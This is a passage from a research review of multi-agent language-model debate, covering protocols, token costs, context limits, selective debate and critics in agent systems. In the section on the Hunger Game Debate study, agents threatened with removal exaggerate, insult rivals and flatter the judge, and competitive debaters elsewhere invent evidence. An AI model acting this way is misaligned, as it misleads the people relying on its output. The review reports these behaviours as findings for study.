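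Let $R(X_0)$ be the lowest error rate an ideal judge can achieve from the first answers alone. Chen and colleagues prove that in the worst equilibrium of a competitive debate, the judge's error rate is exactly $R(X_0)$. It can't be higher, because an ideal judge can always ignore the debate. So the theorem shows that competition doesn't guarantee any improvement, but not that it makes judges worse, which would require a judge who believes misleading arguments.

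Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not rule out the gains Khan and colleagues measured. A competitive debate may also have equilibria in which the messages are informative. Verified quotations make these equilibria easier to reach, because a debater can quote only what the story contains, and the available quotations usually favour the right answer.

A protocol that seeks consensus has a different weakness. Let $M$ be everything the debaters write and $\Phi(M)$ the part on which they agree. Discarding information can never help an ideal judge, so

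$$R(X_0, \Phi(M)) \geq R(X_0, M).$$

When agents discard a disagreement that would have changed the verdict, the judge loses useful information. For example, if one agent finds an input that crashes a program but drops the objection to reach agreement, the judge never learns about the crash.

Chen and colleagues therefore propose a third aim, in which each debater tries to maximize how much its message reduces uncertainty about the right answer, a quantity called mutual information. They conclude that this collaborative debate is at least as good as consensus-seeking debate, which is at least as good as competitive debate. But the ranking depends partly on their definitions, which use the worst equilibrium for the judge in competitive debate and the best one in the other two. If they used the best equilibrium in all three cases, competitive debate could be informative too, and the proof would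 no longer place it last.

### Collaborative debate on error detection

In the practical version, two models first judge the text separately. If they agree, their verdict stands without a debate, so the method can't correct a mistake that both make. If they disagree, each defends its own verdict. Each debater is prompted to propose checks that would settle the question and apply them to both sides, quote the relevant requirements, acknowledge the opponent's strongest correct point and name a possible weakness in its own case. A judge then reads the transcript and decides.

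Chen and colleagues tested this on RealMistake, a collection of model-written responses that people have checked for errors. The main test used 140 responses by GPT-4 to each of three tasks: writing math problems, verifying facts, and deciding whether questions are answerable. They scored each method with F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight:

$$F_2 = \frac{5 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{4 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

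The table gives average F2 scores over the three tasks. The first model in each pair also acted as judge, so the first two rows use the same debaters with different judges.

| Pair | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
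| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

Collaborative debate beat both other kinds for every pair, but its lead over the better single model was small and disappeared for two pairs. In ten repeated runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama, that lead was 2.6 points with one judge and 2.1 with the other. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with collaborative debate than one copy alone, so the method seems to need models that make different mistakes. In competitive debate, replacing GPT-4o-mini with Llama as the judge raised the score from 56.4 to 80.2.

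A bigger problem is that F2 rewards a judge for reporting too many errors. About 62% of the GPT-4 responses contain an error, so a program that flagged every response would score 89.2, more than any method in the table. On the math task, the F1 and F2 scores of GPT-4o-mini and its debates with Llama correspond to the following counts.

| Method | Errors caught (of 87) | False alarms (of 53) | Right verdicts (of 140) |
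|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 85 | 44 | 94 |
| Collaborative debate | 87 | 48 | 92 |
| Consensus-seeking debate | 86 | 48 | 91 |
| Flagging everything | 87 | 53 | 87 |
| Competitive debate | 56 | 28 | 81 |

Competitive debate was still the worst method, but the 25-point F2 gap between it and collaborative debate amounts to 11 verdicts out of 140. Collaborative debate was no more accurate than GPT-4o-mini alone. It did better on the answerability task, where the scores imply 89 correct verdicts, compared with 82 for GPT-4o-mini alone and 87 for flagging everything. Someone who only wants to miss as few errors as possible might reasonably prefer F2, but then flagging every response is a serious alternative.

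The same problem affects the equal-budget comparison. With about 14,700 tokens per response, collaborative debate had a higher F2 than self-consistency with 14 samples from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama. It also beat a vote that sampled both models, which levelled off at an F2 of about 82, even when the vote used 28 calls. That vote controls for the extra computation and the mix of models, but flagging a response whenever either model objects could catch more errors and would be a fairer comparison under F2.

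Results on mathematics were modest. With 16 calls each, collaborative debate between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored 90.6% on GSM8K, compared with 90.8% for Qwen alone. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the debate solved six and Qwen solved four, but with four or eight calls the debate solved fewer than Qwen.

### Can a prompt make a debater seek the truth?

The theory assumes that debaters try to maximize information about the right answer. The experiments rely on a paragraph of instructions to produce this behaviour. The debaters receive no reward for an informative message, and they could not calculate one, since neither knows the right answer. The prompt also assigns each debater a side to defend, as in a competitive protocol. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on prompting and suggest training debaters with a reward for information instead.

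The same doubt applies to their account of competitive debate. A model prompted to win gets no reward for winning, so its bad arguments may come from imitating how people argue when they want to win rather than from a strategic equilibrium. Because the experiments compare three sets of instructions, they show that wording affects the result but give only indirect evidence about incentives.

The prompt's wording changed the arguments. Competitive debaters often invented evidence or overstated their case, while those seeking consensus tended to repeat each other almost word for word. Collaborative debaters did less of both. The more elaborate parts of the collaborative prompt seem to matter little. Without the quotation system, confidence estimates and self-criticism, collaborative debate still scored 85.6 in F2, compared with 86.2 for the full version. Most of the difference from competitive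 debate must come from the rest of the prompt or from skipping the debate when the models agree. Chen and colleagues found that skipping also improved competitive debate, but not enough to match collaborative debate.

### Threatening the debaters with removal

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tried a much harsher prompt. It told agents to put the task first, but also that the discussion was a zero-sum game with only one winner and that the loser would "be removed from the platform". Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) made proposals over several rounds, reading one another's earlier ones. They did not have to defend opposing answers.

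In one version, a "fair judge" commented on every proposal after each round and scored it on qualities such as correctness and clarity. This judge guided the agents, whereas the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments chose between two answers.

| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | With threat | With threat and fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult search questions: accuracy | 24% | 20% | 10% |
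| Research proposals: factuality (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays: factuality (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Persuasive essays: debates drifting off topic | 14.7% | 80.7% | 9.1% |
| Persuasive essays: over-competition score | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The over-competition score combines a language model's ratings of flattery, alarmist language, exaggerated claims about an agent's own work and insults aimed at opponents. The threat increased exaggeration most, followed by alarmist language and insults, and it had far more effect on essays and proposals than on questions with a definite answer. The fall in accuracy from 24% to 20% is small and could be noise, since the main results have no error margins. The decline in factuality is much larger. Ma and colleagues measured factuality by extracting individual claims and having a model check them against web searches.

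The fair judge made the agents less aggressive and their claims more factual, but it halved their accuracy on the search questions. Accuracy also fell with ten agents, from 23% to 10%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the agents converge and discouraged the speculation needed to find an obscure answer. The scoring may have contributed, because it counted a response as right if the correct answer appeared anywhere in it. Listing several guesses would therefore improve an agent's chances, and a judge that asks for clarity would discourage such lists.

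Agents began to flatter the judge when it praised or criticized them based on who they were. When the agents voted on which proposal was worst, they became less aggressive even without an outside judge.

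## What debate costs in tokens, time and context

A debate costs more than a vote with the same number of answers, whatever instructions the debaters receive, because the agents must read each other's answers. Counting the tokens explains most of the difference and shows where a system builder can save.

### Counting the tokens

Suppose $N$ agents debate for $R$ rounds, counting their independent first answers as round one. The question is $Q$ tokens long and every answer is $L$ tokens long. Each agent writes one answer per round, so the debate generates $NRL$ tokens, the same number as $NR$ independent samples.

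The extra cost comes from reading. If the harness keeps the whole transcript, an agent in round $r$ reads the question and all $N$ answers from each of the $r-1$ earlier rounds. Over the whole debate, the agents read

$$\sum_{r=1}^{R} N\,[\,Q + (r-1)NL\,] = NRQ + \frac{R(R-1)}{2}\,N^2L$$

tokens. The second term grows with the square of $N$, since $N$ agents each read $N$ answers. It also grows roughly with the square of $R$, since every new prompt repeats all the earlier rounds. If the harness passes on only the latest round, $R(R-1)/2$ becomes $R-1$. The cost then rises in proportion to the number of rounds, but still with the square of the number of agents.

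With three agents, three rounds, a question of 100 tokens and answers of 300, the totals are as follows.

| Method | Tokens written | Tokens read | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, whole transcript | 2,700 | 9,000 | 11,700 |
| Debate, latest round only | 2,700 | 6,300 | 9,000 |
| Nine independent samples | 2,700 | 900 | 3,600 |

The debate with the whole transcript uses 3.25 times as many tokens as the samples, close to the 3.4 times that Ferreira and colleagues measured. It reads ten times as many, which also agrees with their measurements. Their overall ratio ranged from 2.3 for arithmetic to 4.1 for biographies. Some variation is to be expected, because the ratio for three agents and three rounds is

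$$1 + \frac{3L}{Q+L}.$$

This ratio approaches 4 when the answers are much longer than the question. With a 2,000-token question and 300-token answers, it is only 1.4, because independent sampling also processes the long question nine times.

Larger debates use far more tokens than a single answer. In *GroupDebate* (2024), three GPT-3.5 agents debating for five rounds raised accuracy on arithmetic from 50% to 98%, but used 101 times as many tokens as one agent. On GSM8K, four agents debating for five rounds raised accuracy from 76% to 88% and used 90 times as many tokens.

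### Why a debate takes longer

The debates that Ferreira and colleagues measured took 1.6 times as long as voting, a much smaller increase than the one in tokens. A model reads a token much faster than it writes one, so 9,000 tokens of reading add less time than one would expect from the total.

However, the rounds can't run in parallel, because no agent can start its next answer until the slowest agent has finished the current round. If an answer takes ten seconds and there is enough hardware, nine independent samples finish in about ten seconds, while a three-round debate needs at least thirty. The figure of 1.6 comes from batches of 100 questions on one workstation, which took 20 minutes with debate and 12 with voting. The difference may be larger for someone waiting for a single answer.

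Debates in which the agents speak in turn are even slower. Each agent waits for all those before it, so the time grows with the number of agents as well as the number of rounds (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *CortexDebate*). In the same example, nine answers in sequence would take ninety seconds.

Prompt caching avoids some of the repeated reading. A model computes internal values for each token that depend only on that token and the ones before it. The server can store these values and reuse them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text, so it processes only the new part. In a debate that keeps the whole transcript, the server reads the question once, and each agent then processes only its two peers' new answers in each later round. In the example, this reduces the number of tokens processed from 9,000 to 3,700, and the total no longer grows with the square of the number of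 rounds.

Caching also helps voting, because all nine samples share the question. If both methods use caching, the debate would process about 2.3 times as many new tokens as the vote. Caching saves less if the harness rewrites the early part of the prompt, for instance by replacing old answers with a summary. Cached text still takes up space in the context window.

### When the transcript no longer fits

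In the last round, the window must hold the question, all the earlier answers and the answer that the agent is about to write. For a window of $W$ tokens, this means

$$Q + N(R-1)L + L \leq W.$$

The worked example needs only 2,200 tokens. If each answer included 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the same debate would need about 140,000, more than the 131,072-token window that Ferreira and colleagues used for their corrected runs.

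An overflow can be easy to miss because an agent that runs out of room returns a blank, which counts as a wrong answer. In seven-agent debates between copies of Qwen3.5-27B, 93 to 100% of the final responses were empty on three of Ferreira and colleagues' tasks. In one setting, the model scored 24% on GPQA with a 16,000-token window and 82% with the large one. Anyone who saw only the first score might have concluded that the agents had persuaded each other to abandon correct answers.

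Ferreira and colleagues recommend a context window at least as large as the number of agents times the number of rounds times the maximum length of an answer. This is hard to satisfy with long-reasoning models. Three agents that may each write 40,960 tokens per round would need a window of about 369,000 tokens for three rounds. The agents wrote less than that in practice, but the third-round prompts still reached 100,000 to 112,000 tokens, leaving at most 31,000 for an answer.

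Summaries shorten prompts, but not always enough to fit a model's context limit. In *GroupDebate*, six GPT-3.5 agents read summaries during ordinary debates on competition mathematics, but with three or four rounds the prompts still exceeded the limit and the debates produced no results.

### Reading fewer answers

If each of $N$ agents reads only $k$ peers, the number of answers read per round falls from about $N^2$ to about $Nk$. Li, Du and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* by arranging six GPT-3.5 agents in a ring, where each read its two neighbours instead of all five peers. An answer takes three exchanges to reach the opposite side of the ring.

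The ring reduced input tokens by 43.6% on GSM8K and left accuracy at 84.5%. On a set of algebra problems, it reduced them by 41.5%, and accuracy rose from 64% to 66%, which is within the margin of error. Input tokens fell by less than the 60% drop in peers because every agent still reads the question and its instructions. Li and colleagues started every version from the same first answers, so luck in the first round can't explain the result. Each test had only 100 questions.

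*CortexDebate* chooses the peers. It gives each possible peer a weight, and an agent reads only those with at least the average weight. The weight is

$$W = \frac{C \times R \times I}{S},$$

where $C$ estimates the peer's ability from its model size and amount of training data, $R$ is its average stated confidence, and $I$ measures how much its earlier answers differed from the reader's. $S$ is larger for peers that have taken part in fewer exchanges. (Sun and colleagues adapted the formula from one that management consultants use to describe trust between people.)

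On 1,000 competition problems, five different small models scored 56.3% with this method and 49.2% with Du and colleagues' protocol. A vote scored 47.4%, but it used only one answer from each model, while the debate could use up to six. The method reduced the average input from 6,408 tokens with Du and colleagues' protocol to 3,355. Sun and colleagues' largest reported reduction, 70.8%, is relative to a protocol that uses more tokens, in which agents also review one another's answers.

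In another experiment, choosing peers carefully brought no clear benefit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, had eight copies of GPT-4o-mini debate for 14 rounds, with each copy reading two others' responses. Across five tests, the copies averaged 76.3% when arranged in a fixed ring, 76.9% when each read two random peers per round, and 76.3% when the connections were learned from training questions. All three arrangements used about 57,000 tokens per question.

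The two results are compatible because Sun and colleagues used five models that differed in ability, so some models' answers were more worth reading than others. When the debaters are copies of one model, none is reliably better than the rest, and a selection method has little basis for choosing between them.

### Splitting the agents into groups

*GroupDebate* divides the agents into groups that debate internally for a few rounds. A summary of each group's answers then goes to all the agents, and the groups start another stage. With $G$ groups and $S$ stages, the reading of other agents' text grows roughly as

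$$\left(\frac{N^2R}{G} + NSG\right)L.$$

Adding groups makes the first term smaller, because each agent has fewer peers in its group, but makes the second larger, because there are more summaries to read. The sum is lowest when $G = \sqrt{NR/S}$, which gives four groups of two for eight agents, four rounds and two stages.

The experimental results match this calculation. On MMLU, four pairs used 10% fewer tokens than two groups of four and were more accurate. Compared with ordinary debate, grouping saved up to 42.6% of tokens on GSM8K and up to 51.7% on competition mathematics. It also raised accuracy, but the model was GPT-3.5, which handled long prompts poorly, so a current model might gain less from the shorter prompts.

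### Stopping early

The simplest saving is to hold fewer rounds, since most of the benefit usually comes from the first exchange. When Wang and colleagues stopped the debates with random peers after round 3 instead of round 14, average token use fell from 57,400 to 12,400. Accuracy was 77.3% after 3 rounds and 76.9% after 14.

They also tried rules that stop a debate when the answers settle. One stopped a debate once the majority answer had stayed the same through two successive rounds of revision. It averaged 76.1% and used 13,800 tokens on average. A stricter rule, which also required little disagreement and few changed answers, averaged 77.2% and 18,600 tokens. Neither rule could have used fewer tokens than the fixed limit, because neither could stop a debate before round 3, which is the second round of revision after the first answers.

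Stopping a debate early can make some models less accurate. With GPT-4.1, stopping at round 3 lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 96.0% to 91.3%. These comparisons are also only between debates, and a system builder could use 12,400 tokens to generate independent samples instead.

### Debating only uncertain questions

Most debates start from an answer that is already right. In *iMAD*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2025) compared single answers with debates under Liang and colleagues' protocol. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, both were right on 70.0% of questions and both were wrong on 11.5%. Debate corrected a wrong answer on 11.9% of questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 6.6%. A system that could recognise the 11.9% in advance and debate only those questions would get all of the corrections with a fraction of the tokens.

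*Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) keeps a model's first answer if the model's confidence, measured as the average probability of the answer's tokens, is above a threshold. Otherwise, three agents debate for two rounds, for a total of six calls. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems about stories such as murder mysteries, Qwen-2.5 72B scored 59.4% with this method, using an average of 1.28 calls, compared with 58.7% when it always debated and 58.3% with a vote among nine answers.

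Debate can't account for all of these gains. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 1.02 calls per question on MuSR, so it debated about 0.4% of the questions. Yet its accuracy was 1.5 points higher than the single-answer baseline. Even if every debate had corrected a mistake, accuracy would have risen by only about 0.4 points. The rest must come from some other difference, perhaps in the prompt.

Fan and colleagues object that models are often confident when they are wrong, and that choosing a confidence threshold requires questions with known answers. In their method, the model writes an answer and must then argue against it. A small classifier checks the text for signs of hesitation, using 41 features such as hedging words, and decides whether to hold a debate. They trained the classifier on two datasets and tested it on six others, where it cut token use by up to 92%.

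Debating only selected cases can also keep debate from making answers worse. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) used debate to classify how the parts of an argument relate. Debating every case improved 249 predictions and worsened 236. Debate helped when the first prediction was uncertain, but most of its changes to confident predictions made them worse.

### What disagreement predicts

In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) examined how much can be learned before a debate starts from a signal that takes little compute. They tested two small models on 150 problems from GSM8K and 300 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several passages. Each model used three methods, which were a single answer, a vote among three samples, and a debate in which two agents spoke three times each before a moderator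 decided. Each method was limited to 960 generated tokens.

| Test and model (% right) | One answer | Vote | Debate | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 | 57.7 |
| MuSiQue, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 | 62.7 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 | 90.7 |
| GSM8K, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 | 95.3 |

A selector that picked a method that got the question right whenever one did would beat the best single method on MuSiQue by about 14 points. That overstates what a real selector could achieve, because three attempts will sometimes differ by chance. The GSM8K scores for debate may be too low, since each debater had only 192 tokens for its first solution.

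The signal was the entropy of the three sampled answers,

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a,$$

where $p_a$ is the share of samples that gave answer $a$. It is 0 if all three agree, 0.92 if two agree and 1.58 if all differ. The table compares votes with debates for Llama on MuSiQue.

| Sampled answers | Questions | Vote right | Wrong votes that debate corrected | Right votes that debate spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
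| All the same | 127 | 66 | 17 of 61 (28%) | 18 of 66 (27%) |
| Two the same | 99 | 43 | 14 of 56 (25%) | 17 of 43 (40%) |
| All different | 74 | 12 | 16 of 62 (26%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |

When all three answers differed, debate corrected 16 votes and spoiled only 2. Hu and colleagues conclude that high entropy shows where debate is safe, but not where it is useful. At least two samples had agreed on 31 of the 47 questions where debate helped. Their abstract calls all 31 unanimous, but only 17 were. The signal is the same for those 31 as for the 35 that debate spoiled, so no rule based on disagreement can separate the two groups.

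The last two columns suggest why. Debate corrected about a quarter of the wrong votes whether the samples agreed or not, so entropy is a good predictor of whether the vote is wrong but tells us almost nothing about whether a debate would fix it. Debate was safe on the most disputed questions mainly because so few of the votes were right beforehand. Ministral's results support this. Its debates corrected between 15 and 20% of wrong votes at every level of agreement, but when all three samples differed, they overturned about half of the few votes that were right.

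Debating only when all three answers differed scored 45.0% with Llama and 50.7% with Ministral. These scores are 1.3 and 1.7 points above the better of always voting and always debating, but neither gain is statistically significant. Classifiers that also used the lengths of the question and its passages did no better than this rule, though 300 examples are too few to train them well.

Hu and colleagues then looked for another signal in the 127 unanimous cases. They asked Llama to give one reason why its answer might be wrong, and then to keep or change the answer. It changed all 127, including the 66 that were right. The model may change its answer whenever it is challenged, or it may just have followed a prompt to find a fault. Asking for a reason why the answer might be right would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not try it.

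### The price of one more correct answer

If a method costs $C$ per question and answers a share $p$ correctly, the extra cost of each additional correct answer is

$$\frac{C_{\text{debate}} - C_{\text{baseline}}}{p_{\text{debate}} - p_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

The number of tokens debate uses per additional correct answer depends heavily on the baseline. On GSM8K, Ferreira and colleagues reported accuracies of 87.9% for one answer, 91.0% for a vote among nine and 91.2% for debate. With the token counts from the worked example, debate uses 11,300 more tokens per question than one answer and gains 3.3 points, or about 340,000 tokens per additional correct answer. The vote achieves most of that gain with about 103,000 tokens per additional correct answer. Going from the vote to debate takes another 8,100 tokens per question for 0.2 points, or about 4 million tokens per additional correct answer,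 and a gain that small may not be real. If debate beat the vote by a full point, the figure would be 810,000.

Hu and colleagues' prices for Llama on MuSiQue, about 22 cents per million tokens, allow the same calculation in money.

| Method | Cost of 10,000 questions | Correct answers | Cost per additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among three | $13.26 | 4,033 | baseline |
| Debate on every question | $31.94 | 4,367 | 5.6 cents |
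| Debate only if all three differ | $21.14 | 4,500 | 1.7 cents |

Hu and colleagues estimate that the selective method costs $16.19, assuming about 3.6 calls per question. But it makes three calls to vote on each question and seven more for a quarter of the questions, an average of about 4.75, which gives the higher figure in the table. Input tokens account for nearly all of the cost because every call repeats about 2,000 tokens of passages, so prompt caching would lower all three prices. Training a model on debates would move much of the cost from each question to a single training run.

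Debate pays for itself when a correct answer is worth more than the amount in the last column. If a correct answer is worth ten cents more than a wrong one, debating every question has to beat the vote by at least 1.9 percentage points to cover its extra cost, and selective debate has to beat it by 0.8. With Llama, debating every question gained 3.3 points and selective debate gained 4.7. With Ministral, debating every question lowered accuracy by 2 points, so it would not have been worthwhile even if it were free.

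## Debate in agents that act over many steps

Most of the debates described so far end in a single answer. An agent that repairs a program or researches a company takes many actions with its tools, and each action changes the situation for the next. If it misreads a file at the start, its later steps can all be sensible and still lead to the wrong result. Unlike a bad argument in a debate, some actions, such as sending an email, can't be taken back.

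Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability 95%. The whole task then succeeds with probability

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

If each step has an independent 99% chance of being right, an agent completes 20 steps without an error 82% of the time. Agents can do better on real tasks because they may notice a failed command and try again, but a small improvement per step can still greatly increase the chance of finishing the task.

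People use the word "debate" for three ways of improving results with several agents, and evidence that one works doesn't show that the others do. In open discussion, agents read one another's proposals and revise their own, as in Du and colleagues' protocol. In review, a separate reviewer checks another agent's work and approves it or sends it back, without offering a rival solution. In parallel attempts with selection, several agents work alone, and one of their results is chosen by a vote, a test or a judge.

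### What a critic has to catch

Suppose a reviewer checks every step. It flags a share $c$ of the wrong steps, and the agent then corrects a fraction $g$ of those. It also flags a share $f$ of the right steps, and the interruption spoils a fraction $h$ of those. If a step originally succeeds with probability $q$, it now succeeds with probability

$$q' = q(1 - fh) + (1 - q)cg.$$

At 95% reliability, correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so the reviewer helps only if $cg$ is more than 19 times $fh$. The table assumes that the reviewer catches 80% of wrong steps, that the agent fixes half of those, and that one in five false alarms spoils a correct step.

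| Right steps flagged by mistake | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 95.0% | 36% |
| 0% | 97.0% | 54% |
| 2% | 96.6% | 50% |
| 10% | 95.1% | 37% |
| 20% | 93.2% | 24% |

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured the same trade-off for whole tasks. If an agent alone fails a share $p$ of tasks, and a critic rescues a share $r$ of those failures but disrupts a share $d$ of the successes, the success rate changes by $pr - (1-p)d$. The critic therefore helps only if

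$$p > \frac{d}{r + d}.$$

The critic was a small model trained to predict failure. It could interrupt an agent up to three times in 15 actions, by undoing the last action or adding a warning. On unseen tasks, it ranked a failing example as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time. Yet it improved none of the three agents on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Even with the least harmful version, the score of the agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64.0% to 38.5%.

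On ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, the critic raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. A pilot with 50 tasks had predicted a gain. The critic rescued about 12% of failures and disrupted 56% of successes. At those rates, it helps only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time, and the agent was failing 89% of the time.

Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. The agent often dropped a correct answer and began an unnecessary search. Better predictions from the critic would not have helped much. On HotPotQA, Qwen scored 57.0% alone, 51.0% with the critic and 49.0% with random interruptions at the same rate.

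A critic that interrupted only the runs that were going to fail would have raised Qwen's score to 64.7%. Always choosing the better of two complete runs would have raised it to 68.0%, so starting again rescued more failures than interrupting did. This favours parallel attempts over a reviewer that interrupts, although two full runs use more compute and a real selector would sometimes choose the wrong one. It also suggests that some of the rescues and disruptions were due to chance, since a second run without a critic would have changed some results too.

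A system can undo an action or start again only if it can restore its environment to an earlier state. This is possible in a simulated kitchen, but may not be with a customer's bank account.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes dividing a task into small steps, attempting each step several times and seeking consensus among the attempts. If five independent attempts at a step are each right 95% of the time, their majority is right 99.9% of the time, and a task with 20 such steps succeeds about 98% of the time. But if all five attempts make the same mistake on 1% of steps, the success rate over 20 steps can't exceed 82%. If the vote comes before the action, only the winning proposal is carried out. The vote could split, though, when two different actions are equally good.

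### One agent against several kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In decentralized teams, agents debated in rounds until they reached a consensus. In centralized teams, an orchestrator divided the work and checked the results. Hybrid teams added some direct messages between workers. All systems had the same total budget, so each member of a team could do less than an agent working alone.

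| Task (% solved) | One agent | Independent | Debate | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 35 | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32 | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 63 | 56 | 66 | 62 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52 | 44 | 49 | 51 |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57 | 17 | 33 | 28 |

On a sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, an orchestrator lowered the success rate from 34.4% to 27.8%. That test and the software test used only 20 tasks per model, so the smaller differences on them are weak evidence.

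Agents can easily divide up financial analysis, with one reading regulatory news, another searching company filings and a third assessing operations. The orchestrator improved results by 28 points, and independent agents, which neither exchanged messages nor had a reviewer, improved them by 20. Most of the orchestrator's gain therefore seems to come from working in parallel.

Crafting has no such parts. A single agent makes a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The first two agents used up budget without contributing anything.

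Kim and colleagues also report that errors were amplified 17.2 times with independent agents, 7.8 times with debate and 4.4 times with an orchestrator. These factors estimate, from the tokens in the transcripts, how much extra work coordination failures caused, rather than how many more tasks failed. The average success rates imply that independent agents failed 1.18 times as many tasks as a single agent, debating teams 0.98 times as many and teams with an orchestrator 1.01 times as many. In the statistical model, the amplification factor by itself did not significantly predict success.

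These results support open discussion on some tasks, but only modestly outside finance. They provide little evidence about parallel attempts with selection, because nothing chose among the independent agents' outputs. They also don't isolate the value of a reviewer, because the orchestrator divided the work as well.

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent solved about 45% of tasks. One possible reason, based on Vasudev and colleagues' formula, is that a more successful agent has more successes to disrupt. The threshold is only a rough guide, since debate helped slightly on the office tasks, where a single agent already solved 63%. The statistical model identified the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back for testing, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in success rates.

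The best team size also varies. Kim and colleagues estimated that, under a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four had too little left for their own reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent in web development was lowest with around eight agents.

### How teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 transcripts from seven multi-agent systems and identified 14 kinds of failure. Problems with system design, such as unclear roles, made up 44.2% of the failures. Another 32.3% came from misalignment between agents, for example when one ignored or withheld information, and 23.5% came from poor checking of results.

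Many of the systems already had a verifier, but it often made only superficial checks, such as whether a program compiled. Adding a check against the task's overall goal raised success by 15.6% in one experiment. This supports using a separate reviewer, provided it tests what the user wanted. The shares don't show how often a single agent would have failed on the same tasks.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two forecasting cases that show the difference between discussion and checking. In one, peer criticism eliminated a correct minority view. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

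Discussion can also make it harder to find out what went wrong. In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), the agents of a failed system each assessed the session and then voted privately on which component was to blame. They were more accurate than a single outside model in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, although the outside model made only one call. When the agents read one another's assessments before voting, they tended to converge on the same component, often the wrong one. Questioning each other did not restore the lost accuracy. The result supports having agents judge independently and vote, rather than discuss the failure openly.

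### Debating a portfolio

In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026) had agents with roles such as economist, value investor and technical analyst propose portfolios, criticize one another's proposals and revise their own. The main tests covered 35 historical scenarios between 2021 and 2025. The agents chose one allocation per quarter and could not use tools, so the study tests open discussion of an uncertain decision rather than a long chain of actions.

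The portfolios became more alike, mostly at the first revision. Across 210 runs, they beat an equal split among the available stocks only 33% of the time. The quality of the reasoning in a debate had almost no correlation with the return (0.03).

Huang and colleagues explain the cost of convergence with a standard result about averages. For forecasts $f_1, \ldots, f_n$ with average $\bar f$, and an outcome $y$,

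$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - \bar f)^2.$$

The last term is the diversity of the forecasts. If two agents forecast returns of 4% and 10% and the outcome is 6%, their average squared error is 10 and the diversity is 9, so the squared error of their average forecast is 1. Convergence does not by itself increase this error. If both agents move to 7%, the diversity falls to zero and the error is still 1. If the first agent instead adopts the second's forecast of 10%, the error rises to 16.

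In one set-up, four agents first proposed holding between 10 and 50% of their portfolios in cash. After five rounds of debate, they settled on between 55 and 61%, more than any of them had first proposed. Holding cash helps explain why debate reduced losses. In three test scenarios, the largest fall from a peak averaged 5.3% with a three-agent debate, compared with 9.7% for a single agent and 8.6% for an average of agents that did not debate.

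Huang and colleagues limited how far agents could revise their portfolios when the portfolios became too similar. This raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, by 0.14 (p = 0.028), but the gain shrank to 0.04 with a third agent. Gentler prompts had no measurable effect. Because the study tested several remedies, one result at this level of significance is only weak evidence that preserving disagreement improves performance.

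### Reviewers in working systems

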